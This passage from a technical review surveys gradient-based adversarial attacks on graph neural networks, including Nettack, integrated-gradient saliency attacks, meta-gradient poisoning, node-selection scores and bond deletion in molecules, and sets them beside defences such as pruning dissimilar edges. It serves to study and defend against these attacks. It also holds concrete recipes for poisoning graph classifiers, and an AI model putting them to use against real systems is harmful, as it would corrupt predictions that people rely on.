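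Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiment on Cora-ML. For each node, some pairs of edges moved the loss one way when flipped separately and the other way when flipped together. They sampled pairs that share a node because these are the most likely to interact. Liu, Luo and colleagues process edges in batches and accept a small error, on the grounds that edges drawn from a whole graph seldom share a node. That is reasonable for an attack on overall accuracy. In a direct attack on one node, however, every changed edge connects to that node, so an attacker cannot assume that any pair is independent.

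A fixed ranking can waste part of the attack budget because removing one input can change the importance of another. Let the score be $x_1x_2+0.6\,x_3$, where each input is 1 when present and 0 when removed. Starting with all three present, removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the score by 1 and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 0.6, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank highest. Removing both lowers the score by only 1, since the product is already zero after the first removal, while removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ lowers it by 1.6. An attacker who recomputes the scores after each change, as Nettack does, finds the better pair.

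Recomputing importance after each removal fails when either of two inputs can substitute for the other. Let the score be $\max(x_1,x_2)+0.1\,x_3+0.1\,x_4$, with every input equal to 1. Removing only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ leaves the score unchanged, so the attacker removes $x_3$ and then $x_4$, which lowers it by 0.2. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would have lowered it by 1. The same problem arises when a paper has two neighbours and either one is enough to reveal its topic. Zügner and colleagues accordingly present their search as an approximation, even though it scores each single flip exactly on the simplified model.

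An attacker with access to a fixed model hardly needs a saliency map to choose a single change. A paper in Cora has 2,707 possible links that could be added or removed, and the attacker can find the best change by running the model once for each. Five changes can be chosen in about $1.2\times10^{15}$ ways, so the attacker needs some kind of guide. A saliency map saves the most work when the attacker can make many changes, but that is also when its scores for single edges are least reliable.

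## Experiments that use gradients to choose edges

Researchers who attack a single node usually compare their results with Nettack, the 2018 attack of Zügner and colleagues. Nettack does not use a gradient map to choose edges. It starts from a GCN without the ReLU, trained once on the original graph, and computes a loss for the target $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

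Here $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class, and the loss is positive when another class scores higher. Nettack lists every edge that the attacker may flip without failing the test on the degree distribution, and computes the loss after each flip. It does the same for the permitted word changes. Then it makes the change that gives the highest loss and repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget is used up.

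A gradient map only estimates those losses from the slope at the current graph, so comparing Nettack with a gradient attack indicates how much errors in the estimates weaken the attack in practice.

Zügner and colleagues made this comparison with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), adapted so that every entry stays 0 or 1. The budget was the target's number of links plus two, and they retrained the GCN after each attack. They also tried linking the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. They used two citation networks and Polblogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs that has links but no word features. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still classified correctly.

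| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient (FGSM) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

On the citation networks, the gradient attack was almost as good as Nettack and far better than random links. On Polblogs, it was slightly worse than random links. Zügner and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between gradients and binary inputs, but all three networks have that mismatch. Polblogs differs in having no node features and about 27 links per blog. A typical attack there therefore makes nearly 30 changes, which gives errors more chances to add up. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

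Nettack's advantage also depends on the victim model. Against Column Network, another model that combines information from neighbours, 17% of the Cora-ML targets survived Nettack and 18% survived the gradient attack. Against DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks without any labels, the figures were 2% and 10%. Exact scores for a simplified GCN apparently help little more than gradients when the victim model differs enough from that GCN, though DeepWalk is a clear exception.

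### Integrated gradients in place of plain ones

Wu and colleagues kept the saliency map and tried to improve it. They began with an attack on image classifiers called JSMA, for Jacobian-based saliency map approach. To push an input towards a chosen class $t$, JSMA scores each input entry $x_i$ by

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

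where $F_j$ is the model's output for class $j$. An entry scores highly if raising it helps class $t$ and hurts the other classes taken together. If any wrong class will do, the attacker simply looks for the changes that most reduce the output for the winning class.

Wu and colleagues replaced the plain gradients with integrated gradients, using their separate baselines for removals and additions, and called the result IG-JSMA. For a path of $m$ steps, their preprint gives the edge scores as

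$$IG_{ij} \approx \begin{cases} A_{ij}\,\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{m}\dfrac{\partial F\left(\frac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_{ij}} & \text{for removing edges}\\[2ex] (1-A_{ij})\,\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{m}\dfrac{\partial F\left(\frac{k}{m}(1-A)\right)}{\partial A_{ij}} & \text{for adding edges}\end{cases}$$

The line for removals correctly averages the gradient on the path from an empty graph to the real one. The line for additions seems to contain a mistake. As written, its path runs from an empty graph to the complement of the real graph, in which every real edge is missing. The surrounding text describes a path between the real graph and the fully connected one, which would need $A+\frac{k}{m}(1-A)$ inside the derivative. The pseudocode has a similar problem, because it flips the best feature when the best edge has the higher score. That makes sense only if a low score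 means a high priority, and the text suggests the opposite. Anyone who repeats the experiment from the preprint should follow the text.

The pseudocode also computes all the scores once, sorts them and works down the list, whereas Nettack updates its scores after each change. Wu and colleagues accepted the risks of a fixed ranking for speed. But they took more steps along the path for targets with a small classification margin, and kept adding steps until the attack's performance was stable.

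To compare the two kinds of gradient, they attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in each of three networks and retrained the model on each altered graph. With plain gradients, the share of nodes still classified correctly was 0.04 on Cora, 0.06 on Citeseer and 0.04 on Polblogs. With integrated gradients it was 0.00, 0.01 and 0.01.

The improvement is probably real, since attacks using plain gradients failed on 14 of 300 nodes and those using integrated gradients failed on only 2 of 300. But plain gradients succeeded on at least 94% of the nodes, which left little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues don't report how many changes the attacker could make in this test. A limit of one or two would have distinguished the maps better, because an attacker allowed many changes can succeed even if several are poorly chosen.

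The result for plain gradients on Polblogs is also hard to reconcile with that of Zügner and colleagues, whose gradient attack left 41% of the targets there correctly classified. The attacks differ because FGSM differentiates the loss and JSMA the class outputs, and the versions of the graph and perhaps the budgets differ too. The gap between these two plain-gradient results is about ten times as large as the gap between plain and integrated gradients in Wu and colleagues' test.

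In a second test, they compared the attacks on 40 targets per network, chosen the same way as Nettack's. On Cora-ML, the average margin after the attack was −0.83 for both plain-gradient attacks, −0.84 for Nettack and −0.90 for IG-JSMA. The margins also varied least under IG-JSMA, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.34 for Nettack. A margin cannot go below −1, so here too all four attacks were close to the limit.

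The most direct evidence about the maps comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared them with brute-force removal around a single target. They kept the model fixed, unlike in the attacks. Integrated gradients matched the brute-force results better than plain gradients did. Brute force showed that most edges in the neighbourhood hardly mattered, whereas the plain-gradient map gave nearly all of them some importance and understated the importance of the nodes. The comparison is shown only in drawings, with no measure of agreement. It also covers only removals, so it doesn't test the scores for adding edges, which are more useful because the attacks mostly add edges.

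### Which links the attacks add

In all the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried, the changes were mostly new edges, and these mostly connected the target to nodes unlike it. Attacks that changed only features generally failed. After an FGSM attack, Cora-ML papers that the GCN had classified with a probability of at least 0.8 had many more neighbours with which they shared few or no words.

Their explanation is that a new neighbour with different words and a different topic distorts the average a GCN uses to classify the target. Deleting a similar neighbour only removes some support for the target's class, because the remaining neighbours still support the same class.

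The class-based gradient analysis in the previous section predicts the same preference, but it does not explain why an attack chooses one paper from another field over others. That choice depends partly on word overlap.

The number of links a node already has may also matter. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) used the derivatives of a two-layer GCN to argue that Nettack and two gradient attacks all favour nodes with few links, because degree normalisation gives such neighbours more weight.

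There is evidence against this as a general rule. Zhu and colleagues themselves report that Zügner and Günnemann compared the links inserted by a gradient attack with the original links and found no significant difference in node degree. The two findings are compatible if degree is only one factor. A new neighbour's effect is roughly its weight multiplied by how strongly its features favour a wrong class, so a well-connected paper whose words strongly favour a wrong class can have more effect than a poorly connected one whose words favour it only slightly. The derivation leaves out features, so it cannot show which factor matters more.

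### Removing links between papers with no words in common

If attackers add edges between dissimilar papers, a defender can look for such edges. Wu and colleagues got this idea from a small experiment. They used Nettack to attack the Cora-ML paper that the GCN classified most confidently, and the model then misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. Next, they let training adjust the weight of every edge as well as the model's usual weights. The model classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.912. The edges that lost most of their weight mainly connected papers with little in common.

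Their defence is simpler. Before training, it deletes every edge between two nodes with a Jaccard similarity of 0, meaning that the nodes share no words. On clean graphs, accuracy barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Training took a few seconds longer.

Under attack the difference was large. The table gives the accuracy on the 40 attacked nodes in each network.

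| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, defence | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA, plain gradients | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| JSMA, integrated gradients | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |

Integrated gradients gave the attacker no advantage once the defence was on. On Cora-ML, the model got 10 of the 40 nodes wrong after the integrated-gradient attack (IG-JSMA), 9 after the plain-gradient version and 16 after Nettack. On Citeseer, the numbers were 8, 9 and 9. A likely reason is that a more accurate map for an undefended model ranks the most extreme links highest, and the defence deletes those links. Under IG-JSMA, the defence only partly restored the average margin on Cora-ML, raising it from −0.90 to 0.40, compared with 0.69 before any attack.

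None of these attackers knew about the defence, and one who did could easily avoid it. The rule deletes only links between papers that share no words, so the attacker could exclude those links and choose the most damaging of the rest. Avoiding the rule is even easier if the attacker can also change words. With a budget of seven changes, the attacker could use one to add a fairly common word to the target and the other six to link the target to papers on another topic that contain that word. The rule would delete none of these links.

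A defender could raise the threshold, but genuine citations can also have little overlap, like the one Nettack deleted in the earlier example. The recovery in the table is good evidence about attackers who ignore the defence but weak evidence about those who plan around it, because Wu and colleagues did not test that kind of attacker.

### Removing bonds from molecules

*An edge sensitivity based gradient attack on graph isomorphic networks* (Srinivasan and OmKumar, 2025) describes a later attack that applies edge gradients to graph classification. The attack deletes bonds from molecules to worsen predictions of properties such as toxicity. A rule about shared words has no obvious counterpart here, because bonded atoms are often quite different.

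Part of their model first trains on about 250,000 molecules without property labels. It learns to compress each molecule into a set of numbers $z$ and to rebuild the bonds from them. The training also uses two noisy copies, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and penalises the graphs rebuilt from those. To attack a molecule, Srinivasan and OmKumar rebuild a matrix of bonds from each of the three versions, differentiate the pre-training loss $L$ with respect to each matrix and add up the results:

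$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_0}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_1}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_2}$$

where $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the matrices rebuilt from $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$. They then delete every edge whose gradient is below the average.

The performance metric for three classification datasets was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

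| Dataset | Task | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Does the compound inhibit HIV replication? | 71.7 | 48.2 |
| ClinTox | Did the drug fail trials because of toxicity? | 86.9 | 65.9 |
| Tox21 | Is the compound toxic to 12 biological targets? | 80.8 | 58.0 |

On a fourth dataset, about how readily compounds dissolve in fat, the mean squared error rose from 0.677 to 1.217.

These effects are large, but they provide little evidence about how well saliency maps guide attacks. The map comes from the loss for rebuilding molecules, which contains no information about toxicity or HIV, and not from the prediction. Using the average as the cut-off is also odd. By the first-order estimate, deleting an edge raises a loss only if the derivative there is negative, so the natural threshold is zero.

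Using the average as the cutoff also means that the attack has no fixed budget. If the gradients lie evenly around their average, the attack deletes about half the bonds. Most classifiers would do badly on a molecule missing any half of its bonds, and Srinivasan and OmKumar did not delete the same number of bonds at random for comparison. On the other hand, they launch the attack only when a random draw from a sine curve reaches 0.5, so the scores may include some unaltered molecules, which would understate the damage.

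The same paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives different clean AUCs where it introduces the model (79% for HIV and 95% for ClinTox), and it gives the average fall as 20, 23 and 25% in different places. Its figure of 44% for the fourth dataset is the rise in error divided by the error after the attack. Relative to the original error, the rise is 80%.

### Gradients that pass through training

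The attacks on single nodes choose their changes using one set of weights and rely on a retrained model making the same mistake. An attacker who wants to lower the accuracy of the whole model can take retraining into account from the start. Zügner and Günnemann introduced the usual method in 2019. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the training process to obtain a meta-gradient.

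If $\theta_T$ stands for the weights after $T$ steps of training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ for the loss the attacker wants to raise, the meta-gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla^{\text{meta}}_A = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The term $\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}/\partial A$ is the ordinary gradient map, with the weights held fixed. The product after it accounts for the way a changed graph leads to different weights. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss, at a learning rate $\alpha$, so the effect on the weights builds up step by step:

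$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A,\theta_t)$$

For example, suppose that a model has one weight $\theta$, multiplies it by the average feature of a node and its neighbours, and answers "yes" if the result exceeds 0.6. The only labelled node has a feature of 1 and a correct output of 1, so training sets $\theta=1$. The target node is far from the labelled node and also has an average of 1, so its score is 1 and the model answers "yes".

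Now somebody links the labelled node to a node with feature 3. The labelled node's average becomes 2, training sets $\theta=0.5$, and the target's score falls to 0.5. The answer changes to "no" although nothing near the target has changed. An ordinary gradient of the target's score with respect to that link is 0, while the meta-gradient is −2. (It still overstates the effect, since the score falls by only 0.5.)

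The attacker trains a surrogate, computes the meta-gradients, flips the edge estimated to increase the loss most, and retrains the surrogate on the altered graph. This suits the grey-box setting because it does not require the victim's weights. The attacker usually lacks labels for most nodes, so a common version called Meta-Self replaces the missing labels with the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph.

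Liu, Wang and colleagues used this procedure to test their claim that gradient attacks link different classes. Their budget was 5% of the edges, or about 270 changes on Cora. They tracked homophily, which they measured as the share $h$ of edges that join nodes of the same class. If all $\Delta$ changes to a graph with $|E|$ edges are new links between classes, the share falls to

$$h' = h\,\frac{|E|}{|E|+\Delta}$$

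During their attacks, the measured share stayed close to this lower limit. On Cora it fell from 0.744 to 0.702, about as far as the budget allowed. Nearly every change must have added a link between classes, as the theory predicts.

Adding links between classes is not enough for a good attack, though. DICE, an older method, deletes links within classes and adds links between them at random. It reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.7% to 80.9%, while Meta-Self reduced it to 75.8% with the same budget, a drop about seven times as large. DICE uses some of its changes on deletions, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in these experiments that a gradient map locates weak points in a graph and does more than favor links between different topics.

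Liu, Wang and colleagues then tested how much of the damage depends on the fall in homophily. They added a penalty that dominates the attack's loss as the fall approaches a chosen limit. On Citeseer, the unrestricted attack lowered homophily from 0.587 to 0.549 and accuracy from 69.9% to 58.4%. With the tightest limit, homophily fell only to 0.569 and accuracy to 63.0%. The attack kept 60% of its effect on accuracy with less than half the fall in homophily, and Cora gave a similar result. The limit concerns whether linked nodes share a class, not whether they share words, so the restricted attack might still fail against the defence of Wu and colleagues. However, the results suggest that attackers who avoid the most conspicuous links can find other effective ones.

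They also tried to improve the map. Each round of mixing makes linked nodes more alike, so a GCN's gradients carry less information about how the original nodes differed. Their surrogate therefore keeps three versions of each node's representation side by side, after zero, one and two rounds of mixing. The attack using this surrogate beat the best of four existing attacks in seven of nine combinations of dataset and victim model, and lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 72.7%.

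### The choice of loss

Recent work has improved these attacks mainly by changing the quantity that the attacker differentiates. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, explain what is wrong with the usual choice, cross-entropy. Let $q$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to a node's correct class. The total size of the gradient with respect to that node's class scores before softmax is

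$$\text{cross-entropy: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{negative probability: } 2q(1-q)$$

where negative probability means using $-q$ itself as the loss, as an earlier attack called GraD does. If a node is already hopelessly wrong, with $q=0.01$, cross-entropy gives it a gradient of 1.98. An undecided node with $q=0.5$ gets only 1. An attacker who follows the largest gradients will therefore spend changes on nodes that the model already gets wrong. With negative probability the two values are 0.02 and 0.5, and the attacker turns to the undecided node.

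Their own attack, MetaDist, has a similar preference. A surrogate trained on the clean graph acts as a "teacher" and supplies probabilities $p_c$ for every class $c$, and a "student" trained on the altered graph supplies probabilities $q_c$. The attacker looks for edges that increase the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the unlabelled nodes:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

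Its gradient is small both when the student agrees with the teacher and when the student is confidently wrong. After each change to the graph, the teacher takes one small training step based on the student's gradient to keep its own predictions up to date.

Peng and Xu ran MetaDist and ten other attacks with a budget of 5% of the edges, and trained each victim from scratch ten times. The table shows some of their results for a GCN, as accuracy in per cent.

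| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Random changes | 81.8 | 71.7 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 83.7 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
| Meta-Self | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

PGD, or projected gradient descent, uses gradients but not meta-gradients. With cross-entropy loss, it did no better than random changes, and on Cora the model was slightly more accurate after the attack. A gradient can evidently be useless to an attacker if it ignores retraining and comes from a poor loss. PGD did a little better with only the loss changed to a margin-based one, lowering accuracy on Cora to 80.5%.

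AtkSE, an attack by Liu, Luo and colleagues, averages the gradient along each edge, among other changes. It beat Meta-Self on three networks but lost to it on Cora, so a more faithful estimate of each flip's effect does not reliably make an attack stronger. GraD's new loss improved on Meta-Self on every network tested, by almost 6 points on Cora and by less than 1 on Cora-ML.

The loss is also the main reason for MetaDist's lead. When Peng and Xu replaced the reverse divergence with the ordinary one, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, accuracy on Cora rose from 67.2% to 75.0%, about the level of Meta-Self. Keeping the teacher fixed raised it only to 68.4%. They attribute part of the benefit to the gradients being more than ten times as large as those of GraD. The distribution of the gradients over nodes is a better explanation, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking the same and so cannot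 help an attacker who takes the highest-ranked edge.

All of these maps come from a GCN surrogate, and they are less useful against other models. On Cora, MetaDist lowered a GCN's score by 15.5 points, but it lowered the score of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, by only 5.8. On Citeseer, Meta-Self lowered the GCN's score by 3.8 points and the attention network's by almost nothing. A good part of what the gradients find is therefore specific to the surrogate's architecture, although Peng and Xu describe their attack's transfer as excellent, and it beat nearly every rival by a clear margin.

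They also tested three models meant to resist attacks, but not Wu and colleagues' similarity rule. The closest of the three to that rule is SimPGCN, which is designed to preserve the similarity between nodes' features. Under attack by MetaDist, it lost 5.0 points on Cora, a third of what an ordinary GCN lost. On Polblogs it lost 27.3 points, as much as an ordinary GCN, probably because the blogs have no features to compare.

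## Experiments that use gradients to choose nodes and features

A gradient map gives a score to every link and to every word in every paper, and the word scores are exact for a GCN without the ReLU. But Wu and colleagues found that changing only features generally failed to change a target's predicted class, because a GCN averages features over the neighbourhood, and a changed word alters only one entry of that average while a new link alters them all. Even accurate scores are therefore of limited use to an attacker when every available change has a small effect.

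Wu and colleagues also noticed that nodes with more neighbours were harder to attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same for attacks in general. Leaving the best-connected nodes out of the evaluation made every attack look stronger, especially on PubMed.

### Changing a few words

Wu and colleagues gave no success rates for feature changes alone, but Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) did in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. They attacked 40 correctly classified papers in each of two networks and repeated the test with five random seeds. The attacker could change one to five words, either in the target paper or only in its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

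| Attack | Words changed in | Cora, 1 word | Cora, 3 words | Cora, 5 words | Citeseer, 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | target | 13.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 19.5 |
| SepAttack | neighbours | 9.5 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| Nettack | target | 8.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Nettack | neighbours | 6.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Integrated gradients | target | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Even the best attack failed on more than three quarters of the targets, which supports Wu and colleagues. If Mafi and colleagues chose targets the same way Nettack's inventors did, a quarter of the targets were the papers with the smallest margins, and those alone could account for nearly all the successes.

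For a single target, SepAttack's score for a word is the derivative of the margin in a GCN without the ReLU, although Mafi and colleagues describe their method as gradient-free. Because this derivative has a simple formula, SepAttack takes only 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with 352 for Nettack.

Nettack uses the same kind of simplified model, in which the effects of word changes add up, so with the same weights and the same permitted words it should pick the same changes. It succeeded 7 fewer times in 200 on Cora, probably because of different weights or its rule about which words may occur together. A gap of this size is also weak evidence about the principle behind an attack, because in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* the measured performance of attacks shifted by about 5% on average depending on whether the evaluation included model selection.

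Integrated gradients performed worst and took 154 seconds per target, although they had been the best map for choosing edges in Wu and colleagues' tests. Mafi and colleagues used only 3 steps along the path, whereas Wu and colleagues used 20 for their example. The baseline may also have hurt the results. To score an added word, the method starts from a matrix in which every paper contains every word, and a GCN may behave very differently there than on real papers.

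Changing words in the neighbours worked almost as well as changing them in the target. For a target paper whose three neighbours have no other links, the two-layer model without the ReLU gives a word in the target a weight of about 0.44 in the target's class scores, and a word in one neighbour a weight of about 0.27. The attacker can also add the most damaging word to all three neighbours, but only once to the target.

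Choosing the right neighbour matters more when the attacker can alter only one. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranks the nodes within two steps of the target by how much information each can pass to the target. In a test with 200 random pairs of a target and a desired class, altering the top-ranked node gave better attacks than altering a random one. The node that needed the smallest change ranked first or second in more than 96% of cases.

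### Ranking nodes without seeing the model

That ranking is for a single target. Ma, Ding and Mei (*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, 2020) asked which nodes to alter when the attacker wants to lower a model's overall accuracy but cannot see its weights or predictions. Their attacker may alter 1% of the nodes but none of the best-connected ones, since these are hard to hack in practice, as with celebrity accounts on a social network. The attacker makes the same change $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node.

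They first worked out what an attacker with full access would do. Let $H_{jk}$ be the model's score for class $k$ at node $j$ before softmax. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \left(\max_k H_{jk} - H_{j y_j}\right)$$

To first order, changing the features $X_i$ of node $i$ by $\epsilon$ changes the loss by

$$\delta_i = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon$$

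The derivative $\partial H_j/\partial X_i$ measures how strongly node $i$'s features affect node $j$'s scores. Ma and colleagues take a GCN in which each node averages its own features and its neighbours' with equal weights. They also assume that every path through the network's ReLUs is open with the same probability $\rho$. The expected derivative is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho\,W\,[M^L]_{ji}$$

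where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices and $L$ the number of layers. The matrix $M$ describes a random walk that, at each step, moves to a neighbour or stays put, all with equal probability. The entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk starting at $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps.

The other derivative, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial H_j$, depends on the label and the prediction at node $j$. Ma and colleagues assume that labels and mistakes follow the same distribution at every node, so its expected value is the same everywhere. Everything except the random walk then collapses into one constant $C$:

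$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i] = C\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

The constant does not affect the ranking, so an attacker needs only the graph to compute the sum. Ma and colleagues call this score RWCS, for random walk column sum. It is closely related to PageRank, which follows a walk with random restarts until its probabilities stop changing.

Suppose a paper has three neighbours with no other links, and the walk takes one step. A walk from the central paper stays there with probability 1/4, and a walk from each neighbour moves there with probability 1/2, so the central paper scores $1/4 + 3/2 = 1.75$. Each neighbour scores $1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75$. Changing the central paper should therefore do more than twice as much damage as changing a neighbour, whatever the model's weights are.

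### Why the top-ranked nodes can be a poor choice

Ma and colleagues tested the score by attacking a GCN on Citeseer with feature changes of increasing size. When they changed the features of the nodes with the highest scores, the loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the change, as the first-order estimate predicts, but the accuracy soon stopped falling.

They attribute this to diminishing returns. Suppose that altering node A causes ten mistakes, altering B causes nine of the same ten, and altering C causes four others. Altering A and B, the two nodes with the highest scores, therefore causes only ten mistakes in total, while altering A and C causes fourteen. Such overlaps are common because neighbouring nodes tend to be vulnerable to the same changes.

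The loss is probably another reason, because both it and its derivative are zero for any node that the model classifies correctly. The first-order estimate therefore comes entirely from nodes that the model already misclassifies, and increasing their loss does not lower the accuracy. Cross-entropy, which Ma and colleagues used in the experiment, has a milder form of the same problem.

The corrected method, GC-RWCS, counts nodes instead of adding up probabilities. For each node, it lists the 30 nodes where a four-step walk starting there is most likely to end. It then picks the candidate that appears on the most lists, deletes those lists, excludes the candidate's direct neighbours and repeats. On Citeseer, GC-RWCS raised the loss less than any other method but lowered the accuracy the most once the feature changes were large.

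The table shows accuracy in per cent when the attacker cannot use the best-connected 10% of nodes. JK-Net is a deeper network, here with seven layers, that combines the representations from every layer.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
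| Random choice | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Number of links | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

In every column, the gradient-based score, RWCS, did worse than choosing nodes by their number of links. Against JK-Net on Cora, it did worse than choosing nodes at random. When the attacker could not use the best-connected 30% of nodes, RWCS also did slightly worse than random choice against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer. One possible reason is that it favours the centres of small isolated groups, which a random walk cannot leave, so a change there reaches few other nodes.

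GC-RWCS was the best method in five of the six columns, but its advantage over choosing papers by their number of links was small on the GCN. On Cora, altering random papers lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4.3 points and altering the best choice of papers lowered it by 7.4, so most of the drop came from the feature change itself.

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, put the diminishing returns on a firmer basis. In their simplified model, altering a set $S$ of nodes makes node $j$ misclassified when

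$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{H_{j y_j}-H_{jk}}{(W_k-W_{y_j})^{\top}\epsilon}$$

where $k$ is the strongest rival class. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the lead of the true class divided by how strongly the feature change favours the rival. An attacker who cannot see the model doesn't know the thresholds, so the method treats them as random. If they are uniformly distributed, the best set of nodes maximises

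$$\sum_j \min\left(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji},\; a\right)$$

This is the RWCS total with each node's contribution capped at $a$. It equals RWCS when $a$ is very large, so the experiments isolate the effect of the cap. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.6% with random nodes, to 75.7% with RWCS and to 68.8% with the cap. This is good evidence that the plain importance score fails because it counts the same victim nodes repeatedly.

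### Choosing the features

To build $\epsilon$, Ma, Ding and Mei summed the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature over all nodes. They kept the 2% of features with the largest totals (28 words on Cora) and changed each by 1 in the direction that raises the loss. Because it uses gradients, the attack is not entirely black-box. They argue that an attacker familiar with the task would know roughly which features matter, and that the gradients stand in for this knowledge.

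The 2021 paper largely answered that objection by computing gradients on 20 GCNs trained separately on other splits of the data. The same feature change then worked against a GCN, a JK-Net and a graph attention network, so the attacker needs similar training data but no access to the victim model.

More seriously, the change ignores a feature's current value. Subtracting 1 for a word that a paper does not contain gives −1, and adding 1 for a word it contains gives 2, but no real paper has features with these values.

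*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps every feature within its permitted range and chooses the changes separately for each node. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN without ReLUs, so the effect of changing a feature is exactly the feature's gradient multiplied by the size of the change. For each candidate node, the attacker finds the features that best push each neighbour towards the same wrong class, keeps those that recur most often across the neighbours, and counts how many neighbours would be misclassified.

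This attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3% to 67.6% by changing 2% of the features of 1% of the nodes. When Yang and colleagues gave all the chosen nodes the same feature change, the accuracy fell only to 77.7%, so tailoring the features to each node accounts for about half of the original drop.

In the same comparison, the GCN's accuracy was 83.1% under GC-RWCS and 83.5% under the capped method, so both attacks were slightly weaker than choosing nodes at random, which left accuracy at 82.6%. The 2021 paper had reported 70.0% and 68.8% for these methods. Both papers select nodes in the same way, so the gap most likely comes from the size of the feature change. Comparing node-selection methods by accuracy is of little use unless the feature changes are equally large.

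### Writing the words of fake papers

An attacker who cannot edit existing papers may be able to add new ones. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) uses gradients to choose the words of such fake papers. The attack aims to prepare a few nodes so that any victim later linked to them is assigned to the same class as those nodes.

The attacker picks some attack nodes from the desired class and links two empty fake nodes to each. Next, the attacker temporarily links 20 helper nodes from other classes to the attack nodes and computes, for each helper $v$,

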